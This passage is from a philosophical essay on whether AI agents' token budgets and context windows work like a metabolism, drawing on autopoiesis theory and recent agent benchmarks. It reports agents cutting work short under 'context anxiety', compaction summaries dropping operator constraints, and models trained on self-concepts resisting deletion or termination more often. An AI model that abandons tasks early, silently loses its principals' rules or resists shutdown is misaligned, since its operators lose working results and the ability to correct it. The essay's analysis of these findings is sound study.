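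| Change | Tokens for $10 | Energy per million tokens | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 million | 400 Wh | 800 Wh |
| The price halves | 4 million | 400 Wh | 1,600 Wh |
| Energy per token halves | 2 million | 200 Wh | 400 Wh |
| Both halve | 4 million | 200 Wh | 800 Wh |

When the price halves, the same $10 buys twice as many tokens. The agent still runs the same model in the same loop, each token takes as much electricity as before, and a task that needed 19,000 tokens still needs 19,000. The provider can make this change by editing a price list, perhaps because a competitor has cut its prices. In the third row, the provider has installed better chips and kept the savings. The operator and the agent might never find out, since the bill and the countdown would stay the same.

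A cell also has something like a currency. It converts energy from food into a few substances that can power many different processes. Boden cites a 1996 paper by F. Moran and colleagues for the finding that life on Earth uses only three of them. The best known is adenosine triphosphate (ATP). The cell makes ATP with energy from food, then splits the molecule to release that energy where it is needed, for example to build a protein or pump salt across a membrane.

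An agent can use tokens to search, reason or write, just as a cell can use ATP for transport or repair. But splitting ATP drives the reaction that the cell needs, while subtracting tokens from a countdown only records how much text the model has processed. A server can therefore let an agent continue after its task budget reaches zero, whereas a cell can't use ATP it doesn't have to pump salt.

Splitting ATP releases about 30 kilojoules per mole under standard laboratory conditions and around 50 in a typical cell. The yield is higher in the cell because the cell holds far more ATP, relative to the products of splitting it, than there would be at chemical equilibrium. If the cell stopped making ATP, that ratio would fall and each remaining molecule would release less energy. So chemistry fixes the yield for any given conditions, but the cell's metabolism maintains the conditions that keep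 it high. An agent's work does nothing comparable to maintain the value of its tokens.

A price cut can matter to an agent with a fixed sum to spend, but the extra tokens do not nourish it. A defender of the comparison could liken cheaper tokens to plentiful berries, which give an animal more energy for each hour of searching, although each berry contains as many calories as before. Money would then correspond to the effort of searching, and tokens to berries. This analogy is better than treating the price as the energy content of a token, and it explains why the price cut can matter. But an animal's body extracts energy from berries to maintain itself. The provider's servers use energy to process tokens, and the agent extracts none from them, whether it uses two million or four million.

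### If the criteria for life are abstract

A defender of strong artificial life would say that joules are the wrong thing to focus on. Christopher Langton, who named the field's first conference, held that life is a property of how matter is organised, not of the matter itself. Ray (1995) likewise treats patterns of data as living forms, not as models of anything else. For Ray, a system is alive if it copies itself and can evolve without a preset limit. If he is right, it hardly matters whether the resource that organises a creature's activity is ATP, processor time or tokens.

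Boden argues against removing metabolism from the list of what living things have in common and requiring only that they have some physical basis. Biologists have revised such lists before, but she says that only people who already believe life is abstract have a reason to make this change, and that biology keeps confirming how central metabolism is.

This is a fair point about the burden of proof, but it doesn't refute the reply. Ray could answer that biologists have studied only one instance of life, the one on Earth, and so can't tell which of its features are essential. We would expect to find metabolism in every known organism if all life needed it, but also if all known life had inherited it from the same ancestors.

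We can make more progress by granting that the criteria are abstract and asking whether software meets them. Dorin (1996) did this for Tierra in *Computer Based Life, Possibilities and Impossibilities*. He took self-production as a necessary condition for life and, leaving physical energy aside, asked whether Ray's creatures produce and maintain themselves within their virtual space. He concluded that they do not. A creature's instructions come from a programmer or a parent, and its structure stays the same while it exists. When it copies itself, it makes another creature but does nothing to maintain itself.

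Dorin thinks software can meet his standard, and that a simple pattern in Conway's Game of Life does. Three live cells in a row become a column of three at the next step, then a row again. Each time, the middle cell survives, the two at the ends die, and two new ones appear beside the middle. The pattern lasts only because its cells keep creating the conditions for new cells. Dorin proposes calling such things "virtual life" to distinguish them from living organisms.

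He also argues that no program can be alive because its parts do not really cause anything. This is unconvincing, since a value stored in a computer's memory can affect what the processor does next. But his test of self-production within a virtual space does not rely on that argument.

An agent on a token budget fails the same test as Ray's creatures. Its virtual space is text, such as its instructions, transcript and the files it can edit, and this text lasts without the agent maintaining it. Even in the abstract sense, tokens would count as a metabolic resource only if the agent had to spend some of them to keep itself in existence there.

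A designer could build a system in which an agent must spend tokens to maintain itself. Suppose the agent depends on 30 notes that tell it how to operate, and the system deletes each note after a day unless the agent rewrites it, which uses 200 tokens. Maintaining all the notes takes 6,000 tokens a day. With a daily allowance of 10,000, the agent has 4,000 left for other work. With 5,000, it can renew only 25 notes and loses the other five, which might include its instructions for renewing notes.

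This agent could starve in a way that Ray's creatures cannot, and someone who thinks life is abstract would have good reason to compare its tokens with food. Boden would still call the arrangement a simulation, and Di Paolo and Thompson would object that the program that deletes the notes is not itself at risk. That dispute doesn't arise for ordinary token budgets, because no part of an agent disappears when the agent fails to spend tokens on maintaining it.

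## Whether agents notice and regulate what they have left

An agent doesn't depend on tokens for its existence, but it might manage them as an animal manages food. The functional view requires it to do so, and Di Paolo's concept of adaptivity similarly requires organisms to notice a drift towards danger in time to act. An agent that met such a requirement would track how many tokens it had left, estimate how many the rest of the task would need, and change its plan if it was going to run short.

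Software can supply the amount of budget left, as the countdown in a task budget does. The judgement about the task has to come from the model, and researchers have measured that judgement in some detail.

### Forecasting the rest of a task

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models (GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B) in four environments. In Sokoban, the agent has to push boxes onto marked squares, and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Search-R1, it has to answer questions that take several searches, and in SWE-bench it has to repair real software faults. In Warehouse, which draws on a distributor's sales records, the agent runs a company for about five months and has to keep track of its money, time and storage space at once.

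The researchers recorded a complete run, then showed the same model that run up to the end of the first turn, then up to the end of the second, and so on. Each prompt included how much the agent had used so far and how much it was allowed in total. The model had to answer with a range for the amount it still needed, or with the word "impossible". The researchers could then compare each answer with what had happened in the rest of the run.

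Suppose a successful run took 2,000 tokens, 800 of them in the first two turns. After the second turn, the correct estimate of the tokens remaining is 1,200. A range of 1,000 to 1,300 contains that figure and scores 0.75, because its width, 300, is a quarter of 1,200. A range of 500 to 900 scores zero, as does an answer of "impossible".

Models that were good at the tasks were not reliably good at these forecasts. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between a model's success rate and its ability to predict whether a run would succeed, so either measure accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. On Search-R1, Opus answered the most questions correctly (75.8%), but its ranges contained the true figure only 23.1% of the time, compared with 36.5% for Sonnet. The correlation is a rough estimate because it is based on few data points. The paper counts 20 pairings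 of a model with an environment, but Warehouse has no success rate, which would leave 15.

In all 20 pairings, models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On runs that ended in failure, they still judged success feasible more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone, and their answers changed sharply only in the last fifth of the run. In Warehouse, Opus and Sonnet each scored 33.3% on their first forecasts of feasibility. Half of those cases were feasible, so a model would get exactly this score by giving the same answer every time. Over all turns, the two models scored between 63% and 65%, which suggests that they learned from what happened during a run. But when models recognise a shortage only near the end, they have little budget left to save.

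Even so, the forecasts had some practical value. Ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, depending on the model. The success rate would have fallen by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. GPT-5.2 would have saved the most, but it also had the highest rate of false alarms.

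The savings are probably large, even though the models recognise failure late, because the program needs only one answer of "impossible" to act. If a model had a 10% chance of giving that answer at each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so at least once in ten turns about 65% of the time, even though it would usually answer "feasible" at any single turn. The savings were almost nil on Search-R1, where most runs lasted only a few turns.

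Lin and colleagues also compared the models' predictions with simple arithmetic. If an agent has spent $40,000 in the first four of twelve turns, the arithmetic predicts that it will spend another $80,000 in the remaining eight. In Warehouse, the models usually predicted their use of storage space better than this method did, especially early on, but the arithmetic was often just as good at predicting total cost.

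The recorded runs had no budget constraint, so the study tests forecasting and not how agents behave under scarcity. A model might economise when a countdown gets low even if it forecasts badly, or ignore its own forecast even if it forecasts well. The models also made these forecasts only because they were prompted to, whereas animals get hungry without prompting. But hunger is a signal that an animal is short of food now, not an estimate of how much food the rest of a journey will take, so an agent could forecast poorly and still have something that works like hunger.

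Training improves some of these abilities more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Sokoban examples. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%, which they take as a sign that the model already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it. After further training with reinforcement learning, its estimated ranges contained the true figure only 47% of the time. The skill also transferred poorly. Models trained on one environment and tested on another kept between 17% and 36% of the score they had gained, so most of what they learned was specific to the training environment.

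### One task at very different costs

Part of the difficulty is that the same task can take very different numbers of tokens. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software repairs, four times each, and found that the same agent could use up to thirty times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another. On average, though, the most expensive of the four attempts cost about twice as much as the cheapest.

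Suppose an agent attempts the same repair twice, using as few as 200,000 tokens on one attempt and as many as six million on the other. An operator's budget of one million tokens would be five times what the agent needed on the first attempt and a sixth of what it needed on the second. A person who walks the same route twice uses roughly the same energy each time, so a walker has a better chance of learning what the route requires than the agent does of learning what the repair requires.

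The extra tokens did little for accuracy, which rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next cheapest and then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, agents kept reopening and re-editing files they had already worked on. Bai and colleagues also compared 230 tasks that every model solved with 100 that none did. The models generally used more tokens on the unsolved tasks, whereas an agent that could recognise a hopeless task would have stopped early. The mounting cost of those tokens didn't make the agents give up. The difference was under half a million tokens per task for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi-K2.

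The researchers then asked each agent to estimate its token use before it began the repair. The agent could inspect the code first. All eight models underestimated their use, and the highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, whereas GPT-5.2 used less than 6% as many.

Jiaxin Pei, one of the researchers, says in Smith's *How are AI agents spending your tokens?* (2026), "Agents are not capable of predicting their own token costs." The paper's conclusion is milder, since the estimates were better than chance and could help to identify expensive tasks in advance. Even a model with an accurate picture of its own abilities would make some errors, because an agent may find a bug immediately in one attempt and search the wrong files in the next, and no estimate made beforehand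 can be right for both.

### What agents do when they can see their budget

Forecasting studies don't show whether seeing a budget changes how an agent behaves. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. The budget limited the number of calls to each tool, not the number of tokens. An ordinary agent worked under this limit without a running count of its calls. Other agents had a Budget Tracker, a short text that the software added after each tool result to show how many calls the agent had used and how many it had left.

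The tracker raised accuracy in all nine comparisons, which covered three models and three sets of questions. The gains were small. On one set, called BrowseComp, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 12.6% to 14.6%, with a spread of about 1.2 points between repeated runs. The researchers also varied the limit on that set:

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Correct | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
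| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.87 | 0.60 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.77 | 1.33 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.24 | 1.36 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.48 | 1.09 | 6.8 cents |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the agent with a tracker and a limit of 10 calls did as well as the ordinary agent with a limit of 100, and cost 31% less. The comparison at equal limits is more revealing here. When both agents were limited to 10 calls, seeing the budget made the agent with the tracker spend more. It searched more, opened nearly twice as many pages and cost about 31% more than the agent without it.

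This fits how the ordinary agents failed. With 100 searches available, they made about 14 and stopped, either because they had settled on an answer or because they were stuck. They had no running reminder of how many searches they had left. For such an agent, the tracker is less like hunger than like learning that there is plenty of food. An agent that knows it has searches left can also use them to check its answer.

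But the tracker gave agents advice as well as figures. Its first message explained how to use tools at different budget levels, and each later one told the agent to make the best use of its resources. An agent might search more because of this advice, whatever figure appears beside it. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to give some agents only the figures and others only the advice.

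### Context anxiety

The best-known case of an agent responding to what it has left is Devin, a coding agent that Cognition rebuilt around Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition reported that this was the first model it had seen that was aware of its own context window. As the window filled, the model summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly so that it could finish. Sometimes it took shortcuts or left work incomplete even though it still had plenty of room.

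Cognition called this "context anxiety" and first tried to correct it with instructions. A reminder at the start of the conversation was not enough, so the engineers added another at the end. They got better results by turning on Anthropic's one-million-token version of the model while capping use at 200,000 tokens in their own software. The model then behaved normally, apparently because it greatly overestimated how much room Devin would let it use.

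The model's other habits changed with how much of its context window was left. It ran many tool calls at once early in a session and grew more cautious later. Near the end it wrote more notes to itself, and occasionally used more tokens on them than on the problem. The notes sometimes left out important details of the task, so they were not always good enough to work from.

These are a developer's observations, not a controlled study. Cognition did not report how often the model stopped early before and after the change, and the long-window version may have differed in other ways. The company also did not explain how the model got information about the size of its window. The obvious candidate is the running count of remaining tokens that Anthropic introduced with Sonnet 4.5. But Cognition found that the model consistently underestimated how much room it had left and gave precise figures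 that were wrong. A model that only read off an accurate count would not do that, so its own estimates probably played some part.

Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes the same behaviour in agents on Sonnet 4.5, which rushed to finish as they neared the end of the window. Anthropic first relied on compaction, which frees space in the window, but the model kept cutting work short. The engineers therefore turned to context resets, in which the software starts a fresh agent with an empty window and gives it a structured account of the work so far. If the model had been responding only to a shortage of space, compaction should have been enough.

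The first systematic study suggests that a model can behave this way without a countdown. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' limits. The researchers then used other language models to check each attempt for statements that the task was too long to complete.

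Such statements accompanied 73.4% of the failures of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66.3% of those of DeepSeek R1, two older models that gave up on nearly all of the hardest puzzles. For Sonnet 4.5, the model that gave rise to the term, the share was only 10.7%. This doesn't contradict Cognition, since a single puzzle is very different from an hours-long coding session.

Igbinedion and colleagues traced the problem partly to bad estimates. After each attempt, they asked the model how many tokens the solution had required. Models that had expressed the worry overestimated by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. With the model and the number of disks held constant, attempts that expressed the worry were 15 percentage points less accurate. When they succeeded, they were 54% longer.

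These are correlations. The researchers did not vary what the models were told about their budgets, and they collected the estimates only after the attempts, so the bad estimates may not have caused the models to give up. Their attempt to train the behaviour away is more informative. They trained another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on the reasoning from successful solutions that contained no such worry. When the model had trained only on puzzles with even numbers of disks, the share of its attempts on seven-disk puzzles that showed signs of the worry fell from 63% to 34%. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, so the model's extra effort mostly still ended in failure.

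"Anxiety" is a convenient label for a pattern in text and behaviour. A model may write that a task exceeds its capacity because it learned the phrase in training, and these findings can all be explained without assuming that it feels anything.

### What later models do

Anthropic had to revisit the resets when it moved its software from Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5, and its article *Scaling Managed Agents* presents this as an example of an assumption that went stale. According to Business Data Solutions' summary of the article, also titled *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026), the behaviour had disappeared in the newer model and the resets had become "dead weight". Hunger does not disappear from one generation of animals to the next, and a species that lost it would not last long, whereas the newer model lost the habit and worked better.

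The habit returned in at least one setting. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with software that lets a model compact its own history. They set limits of between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens, showed the models how much they had used, and warned them near the limit. They also told the models to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of the space.

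The models handled the warning differently. At a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus 5.5 usually acknowledged it and gave its answer instead of making room to continue, which resembles what Cognition had seen a year earlier. The other three mostly compacted their history and carried on. GPT-6.1 Sol benefited most from choosing when to compact. At a limit of 32,000 tokens, it answered 56% of questions about government finances correctly, compared with 21% when the software made that choice.

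Devoto and colleagues then removed the one-sentence instruction to wait from the prompt. With the limit still at 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 first compacted when it had used 29% of the space, compared with about 84% before. Opus 5.5, which had hardly ever compacted with the instruction, first did so at a median of 16% without it.

This early tidying sometimes lowered scores. At limits of 128,000 and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about eight points lower than when the software managed their history, while GPT and Opus showed no comparable change. Devoto and colleagues suggest that training may explain the tidying, since Kimi K3's developers penalised overly long runs. A functionalist might compare this with evolution, which produced appetites by favouring some behaviours over others. But the penalty favoured short runs rather than the preservation of context.

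*CTXAgent* (2026) found similar differences among seven models that had identical instructions to manage their own context. Haiku 5.5 and Muse Wonder never compacted in six sessions. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable kept their contexts very small in sessions that mixed different kinds of work. This cut costs by 26% for Astra and 17% for Fable. But Astra completed 71 of 80 steps in a scientific programming test, compared with 76 when it could not manage its context, while Fable's score hardly changed.

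Many agents respond to information about what they have left, and some use it well. But how they respond depends on the model, the software and the wording of the prompt, and can change completely with the next release.

### When the signal is false

Cognition's remedy raises a problem for the comparison between tokens and food. The real limit stayed at 200,000 tokens. Only the apparent limit changed, and the model's behaviour followed it. The agent did better work when tokens no longer appeared scarce. A starving animal given a drug that took away its hunger might stop looking for food, and its reserves would keep falling until it died.

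One could argue that Sonnet 4.5 did not need its context window in the way that an animal needs food. If a system needs a resource, falsely believing that it has plenty should put the system at risk. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have had such a belief about its context window, and was no worse off.

A functionalist can reply that bodily signals err too, as when animals seek out saccharin. The urge to breathe is a clearer case, because it depends mainly on the level of carbon dioxide in the blood rather than oxygen. A diver who breathes fast and deeply before going under lowers her carbon dioxide, and may then feel no strong urge to breathe even when her oxygen is dangerously low. Her behaviour follows the signal rather than the resource, as the model's did. If her urge to breathe still expresses a need, then following the signal can't be what disqualifies the agent.

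The reply is right that animals and agents both act on signals, since neither can act on a resource in any other way. But the diver can lose consciousness underwater when her brain runs out of oxygen, however weak her urge to breathe. Her signal counts as mistaken because it is supposed to track a condition of her body. The apparent window of one million tokens was false only because Cognition had chosen to cap it, and Cognition could have made it true by removing the cap.

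A better functionalist reply is that the deception was harmless only because Devin's own systems for compacting and summarising handled the real limit for the model. Without them, a model that overestimated its window might have hit the cap halfway through an edit. Similarly, a hospital patient on a drip can lose all appetite without starving because the nurses make sure she gets what her body uses, but she still needs food.

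This weakens the argument from false signals, because an agent's indifference to a false report may show only that it has good caretakers. But the caretakers do different things in the two cases. The drip supplies something the patient's body constantly uses, and in the same amount even when she has no appetite, while Devin's software kept a piece of work from being interrupted.

An experiment could separate the effect of the reported limit from the effect of the real one. It would need four groups of agents, one for each combination of a real limit and a reported limit, each set at either 200,000 or one million tokens. Cognition has informally compared the two groups with a real limit of 200,000. The most useful addition would be agents that had a million tokens but were told they had 200,000. If they also cut their work short, that would confirm that a report of scarcity is enough to cause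 the behaviour, even when the report is false. It would not show whether the agents had anything to lose.

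## What is lost when the resource runs out, and who decides

Whether an agent has anything to lose depends on what we take the agent to be. A membrane separates a cell from its surroundings, so we know what is lost when the cell dies, but an agent has no such boundary. If someone says that an agent dies when its tokens run out, "agent" might mean the trained model, a single run, or the pattern that builds up in the context during the run. *Slipstream* (2026) describes that context as the agent's working state, a record of observations, constraints, partial progress and unfinished goals.

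### What "the agent" might refer to

In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) describe when a model would cease to exist, depending on what it might mean by "I". If the model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, it ends only when no copy of them exists. If it is a running process, it ends when the process stops, even if someone has saved the context and loads it again. They also consider the model's family, its goal and its preferences, all of which can outlast a single run.

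None of an agent's limits affects the model's weights. A server reads the weights to produce each token but doesn't alter them, even over ten million tokens. A company might delete an old model because too few customers pay for it, but not because one agent's budget ran out. The weights also keep nothing from a run. Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, point out that when all copies are made from one unchanging original, changes in one copy don't affect later copies. An agent's runs relate to its weights in the same way.

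A running process has the opposite problem of ending too often. Since each request carries the whole history, a different server can handle each one. The earlier security audit took three requests. If the agent were the process that answered a request, it would have ended three times, each time with more than 80,000 tokens left, and more tokens would not have kept it going.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggests a longer-lived candidate in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. In his view, we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* explains the idea with an online shopping cart, which is still one cart even though many machines around the world implement it. On this view, a run lasts as long as its thread, despite gaps between requests. Chalmers calls such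 entities quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs, so his proposal doesn't require them to have minds.

| What "the agent" means | Tokens or money run out | The context window fills up |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | No effect | No effect |
| A single run | It stops, and the operator can usually resume it | It continues from a summary or stops with an error |
| The pattern in the context | It stays in storage, inactive | Part of it disappears from what the model reads |

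Running out of tokens or money stops work but destroys nothing listed in the table. Only a full context window causes a loss, and that loss is limited to the pattern.

### A long task that outgrows its context

In an example from Anthropic's *Claude Cookbook*, an agent works through a queue of customer-support tickets. For each one, it classifies the problem, searches a knowledge base, sets a priority, chooses a team, drafts a reply and marks the ticket complete. Suppose there are 50 tickets, each adds 5,000 tokens to the context, and the operator's program requests a summary at 150,000 tokens. The agent reaches that threshold as it finishes ticket 30. The server then replaces the history with a summary of perhaps 2,000 tokens, and the agent starts ticket 31 from that summary.

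Much of the agent's work is recorded outside the context. The ticketing system still lists 30 tickets as complete and holds the replies. If the agent saved notes with Anthropic's memory tool, they remain in files on the operator's storage. The transcript may also survive. In Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models, compaction changes only what the model reads, and the full message history remains.

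The model no longer receives the articles it looked up, the exact wording of its replies, or its reasons for giving ticket 12 a high priority. It may also have lost an instruction the operator gave in passing, such as not to promise refunds by a particular date. If ticket 40 resembles ticket 12, the agent may repeat the same search or set a different priority. With OpenAI's encrypted version, the operator can't check what the agent has kept.

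Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAct-Bench*, measured how much such losses matter. They chose 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, and interrupted a successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then cut the history to about a tenth of its length, and the original agent continued from the summary, with only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. On average it completed 56.7% of the tasks, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. Some of the failures might have happened even with the full history, since the agent was allowed no extra actions and could fail a task it had solved three times before.

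The damage depended on where the agent's progress was stored. In web searches, where the findings existed mainly in the context, success fell from 52.9% when the interruption came early to 34.6% when it came late. In software repairs it rose from 64.0% to 86.1%, because by the later point the agent had already changed the files. Chen and colleagues also had the agent continue some repairs with no history and no summary. It succeeded 71.9% of the time when it started from the files as they stood at the three-quarter point, but only 15.6% of the time when it started from the original files, probably because it had too few actions left to redo the work.

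Rules are more vulnerable than results because they often exist only in the context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had to rebuild existing programs. The first message gave the agents three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the model was instructed to keep constraints when summarising. The model writes each new summary from the previous one, so it cannot recover a rule that has been left out. Part of the increase may reflect which models compacted most often, since omission rates differed greatly between models. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

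### Whether a pause can be a death

A rate limit interrupts an agent without causing any of these losses. Suppose the support agent's next request contains 50,000 tokens, but the company's other agents have used up its allowance of 2 million input tokens a minute. The allowance refills at about 33,000 tokens a second, so the program waits a second and a half and tries again. The model then receives the same text it would have received without the wait. The text would be the same even after a month's wait, if the company had reached its spending cap. Some customers might have given up by then, but that is a loss to them and the company.

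An agent can also lose information without pausing. In the newer version of compaction, according to Anthropic, the server can write the summary while the agent keeps working, and the program swaps it in when it is ready. The June 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Context windows* also describes how the server removes the model's earlier reasoning after a new user message, however much room remains. An agent may therefore lose most of its history without being interrupted, and an interruption doesn't necessarily mean that it has lost any.

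Philosophers of biology have long disagreed about whether a living thing's metabolism can be interrupted. Boden allows that it can stop and restart. Metabolism slows drastically in a hibernating animal, and it may have stopped altogether in a seed or spore that has been frozen for centuries. She observes that we call this "suspended animation" because a spore that could still metabolise in suitable conditions is not dead.

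Maturana and Varela allow no such gap. They write that an individual's identity "is never interrupted" during its history. Boden quotes their statement that losing autopoiesis is "disintegration as a unity and loss of identity, that is, death". She explains that this follows from the role they give autopoiesis. If self-production is what makes a cell a single thing, no single thing is left in which it could start again once it stops.

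Frozen embryos are hard to reconcile with Maturana and Varela's view. Children have been born from embryos kept for more than twenty years in liquid nitrogen, which is cold enough to stop nearly all chemical reactions. Maturana and Varela would have to say either that some trace of self-production continued, or that the embryo died and a different one appeared when it thawed. Boden's account is more plausible because it lets us say that the same embryo stopped and resumed.

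Both accounts concern organisms, so applying them to software agents is an inference. On Boden's view, a month's pause would not prevent an agent from being alive if it metabolised in the first place. But pausing does not give an agent a metabolism. A spore keeps within its own body the means to take in food and rebuild itself. The paused support agent has only the means to resume answering tickets, and even these are divided between the operator's files and the provider's servers.

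Maturana and Varela would probably say that an AI agent isn't autopoietic, because it doesn't produce its own parts. If it were, their view implies that a pause would kill it, and that whatever resumed would be a new individual with the old transcript. Since an agent's computation stops between requests, it would die after every request, even if it never reached a limit.

Something that can stop and resume may still have been maintaining itself, as the embryo was before it was frozen. Freezing halts the embryo's decay as well as its upkeep. If its metabolism stopped at body temperature, the embryo would soon be beyond rescue. The support agent needs nothing like a freezer, because its transcript does not start to decay when the work stops. We can therefore conclude little from a pause until we know what would have happened to the system if it had stopped under its normal conditions.

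### The zookeeper and the operator

Another argument against the analogy is that the operator controls everything. Operators set the budget, decide whether to keep or delete the transcript, and can write their own instructions for the summary. According to *Encyclopaedia Autopoietica*, a compendium of terms from this tradition, Varela drew a relevant distinction between allonomous systems, which can be controlled from outside, and autonomous systems, whose control arises from their own constitution.

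A captive animal's hunger is its own even though a keeper rations its food, so outside control over the supply doesn't disqualify an agent from having needs of its own. If a zookeeper cuts a wolf's ration from two kilograms of meat a day to 200 grams, the wolf will lose weight and eventually die. The keeper will have misjudged what the wolf needs, even if the smaller ration saves the zoo money.

Even if an operator has far more control over an agent than a zookeeper has over an animal, because people designed the agent and can rewrite its memory, that control doesn't show that the agent lacks needs. Breeders, for example, selected chickens that grow quickly, and farmers restrict the feed of the birds they keep for breeding, which would become too heavy if they ate freely. These birds are still hungry, even though people have influenced both their appetite and their ration.

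The remaining issue is whether the agent has a need that its ration could fail to meet. One test is whether some amount of the resource would be too little regardless of what people wanted from the system. The wolf meets this test because it uses energy even when it does nothing all day, and it will die without food.

The support agent has no minimum token requirement independent of its workload. A budget of 100,000 tokens is too small for 50 tickets, which take 250,000, but it is twice what the agent can use if the operator shortens the queue to ten. The agent needs no tokens when there are no tickets, so its maintenance rate, in the terms biologists use for starving bacteria, is zero. The test here is whether a system still needs resources when it has no work. This test is an inference, but it fits Bich and Arnellos's argument in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis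 necessarily involves intrinsic instability as well as self-production, since an unstable system needs resources just to persist.

A defender of the analogy might reply that the agent is the activity of doing its task, so without tokens there is no agent. But by this standard, anything that takes time or fuel to complete would have needs. A football match takes ninety minutes. If fog ends it after an hour, the players may be disappointed, but we wouldn't say the match had an unmet need.

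### Whose loss a lost context would be

If the agent itself loses anything, it is probably the context it has accumulated over a long run. Suppose the support agent has worked in one thread for months and has developed particular ways of dealing with regular customers. The text is then deleted or reduced to a short summary, and the operator has kept no copy.

There is a real case that an individual has lost something. Most of the text came from the agent's own activity and influenced what it did next. Starting again from the same weights would not recreate it, since separate attempts at even a single software repair can go very differently. On Chalmers's account, the customers were also talking to the thread, so destroying it would end that interlocutor. A backup would not fully undo the damage, because a model with a window of 200,000 tokens can't take in a history of 600,000 at once.

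Compaction is harder to classify than deletion. In *Beyond Disintegration*, Stendera (2022) discusses Maturana and Varela's distinction between a system's organisation (the relations it must keep to remain the kind of thing it is) and its structure (the parts and relations that currently make it up). An organism survives constant changes to its structure, but not a change to its organisation. Stendera wonders whether enactivists should also allow for a disintegration that redefines a system without destroying it. After compaction, the support agent could be the same individual with a poorer memory, or a successor with some inherited notes.

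Maturana and Varela distinguish the history of one individual from a lineage, in which each new member arises as a modification of the one before. A chain of summaries resembles a lineage in that each summary comes from the last and passes on its omissions, but we could equally call it one individual that forgets. Maturana and Varela hold that a cell, as an autopoietic system, specifies its own boundaries, so an observer who draws them elsewhere is mistaken. Nothing in the support agent's thread specifies how much of the text must survive for it to remain the same thread. The operator or a philosopher has to decide, which is a reason to doubt that the thread has an identity of its own to lose.

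Asking the agent would not help, because its protest against losing its context might reflect how its developers described it. An agent with a different description might approve of the same loss. Hao and Ho trained five open models on statements about what "I" refers to, after removing anything that expressed a preference or a value. Models trained to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than before, and those trained to identify with a running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. Resistance to the other changes fell more often than it rose.

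What survives compaction also suggests that the summary serves the task, as Anthropic's default instruction requires. In 44 real coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, summaries dropped 6.2% of the user's requirements for what to build, but about 36% of instructions on how to work or what to leave alone. These figures are approximate because language models extracted and judged the instructions. The difference is easy to explain if the model keeps what it needs to continue the job. People forget instructions too, so this doesn't prove that the pattern has no interest in itself, but it gives no sign that the pattern is preserved for its own sake.

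Salle and colleagues also tried saving the full history to a file that the agent could consult after each compaction. In their test of reproducing research papers, this made little difference to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The web-search agents, by contrast, did worse without their lost text, but that text was evidence for an answer that somebody else wanted.

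Of the agent's limits, the context limit comes closest to a need, because running out of room destroys part of the pattern, and a larger context window would have kept it whole. But the pattern runs short of room only because it keeps growing, whereas a plant needs water even when it isn't growing. If the support agent stopped work with its context nearly full, the pattern would need nothing further from the agent, and the operator could keep it indefinitely.

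The conclusion would be different for the imagined agent that has to keep rewriting its notes before the system deletes them. Its allowance could be too small even if the operator gave it no work, and it would then lose notes that its own activity had been preserving.

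## Agents that must earn the tokens they run on

Researchers have built several agents that use up their allowance just by running, even when they have no work to do. These agents must earn more to keep going, and they stop when their balance reaches zero. *AGI Needs Hunger* points out that all biological intelligence works under metabolic scarcity, and argues that artificial systems will need an "artificial hunger" of this kind to develop real agency and consciousness.

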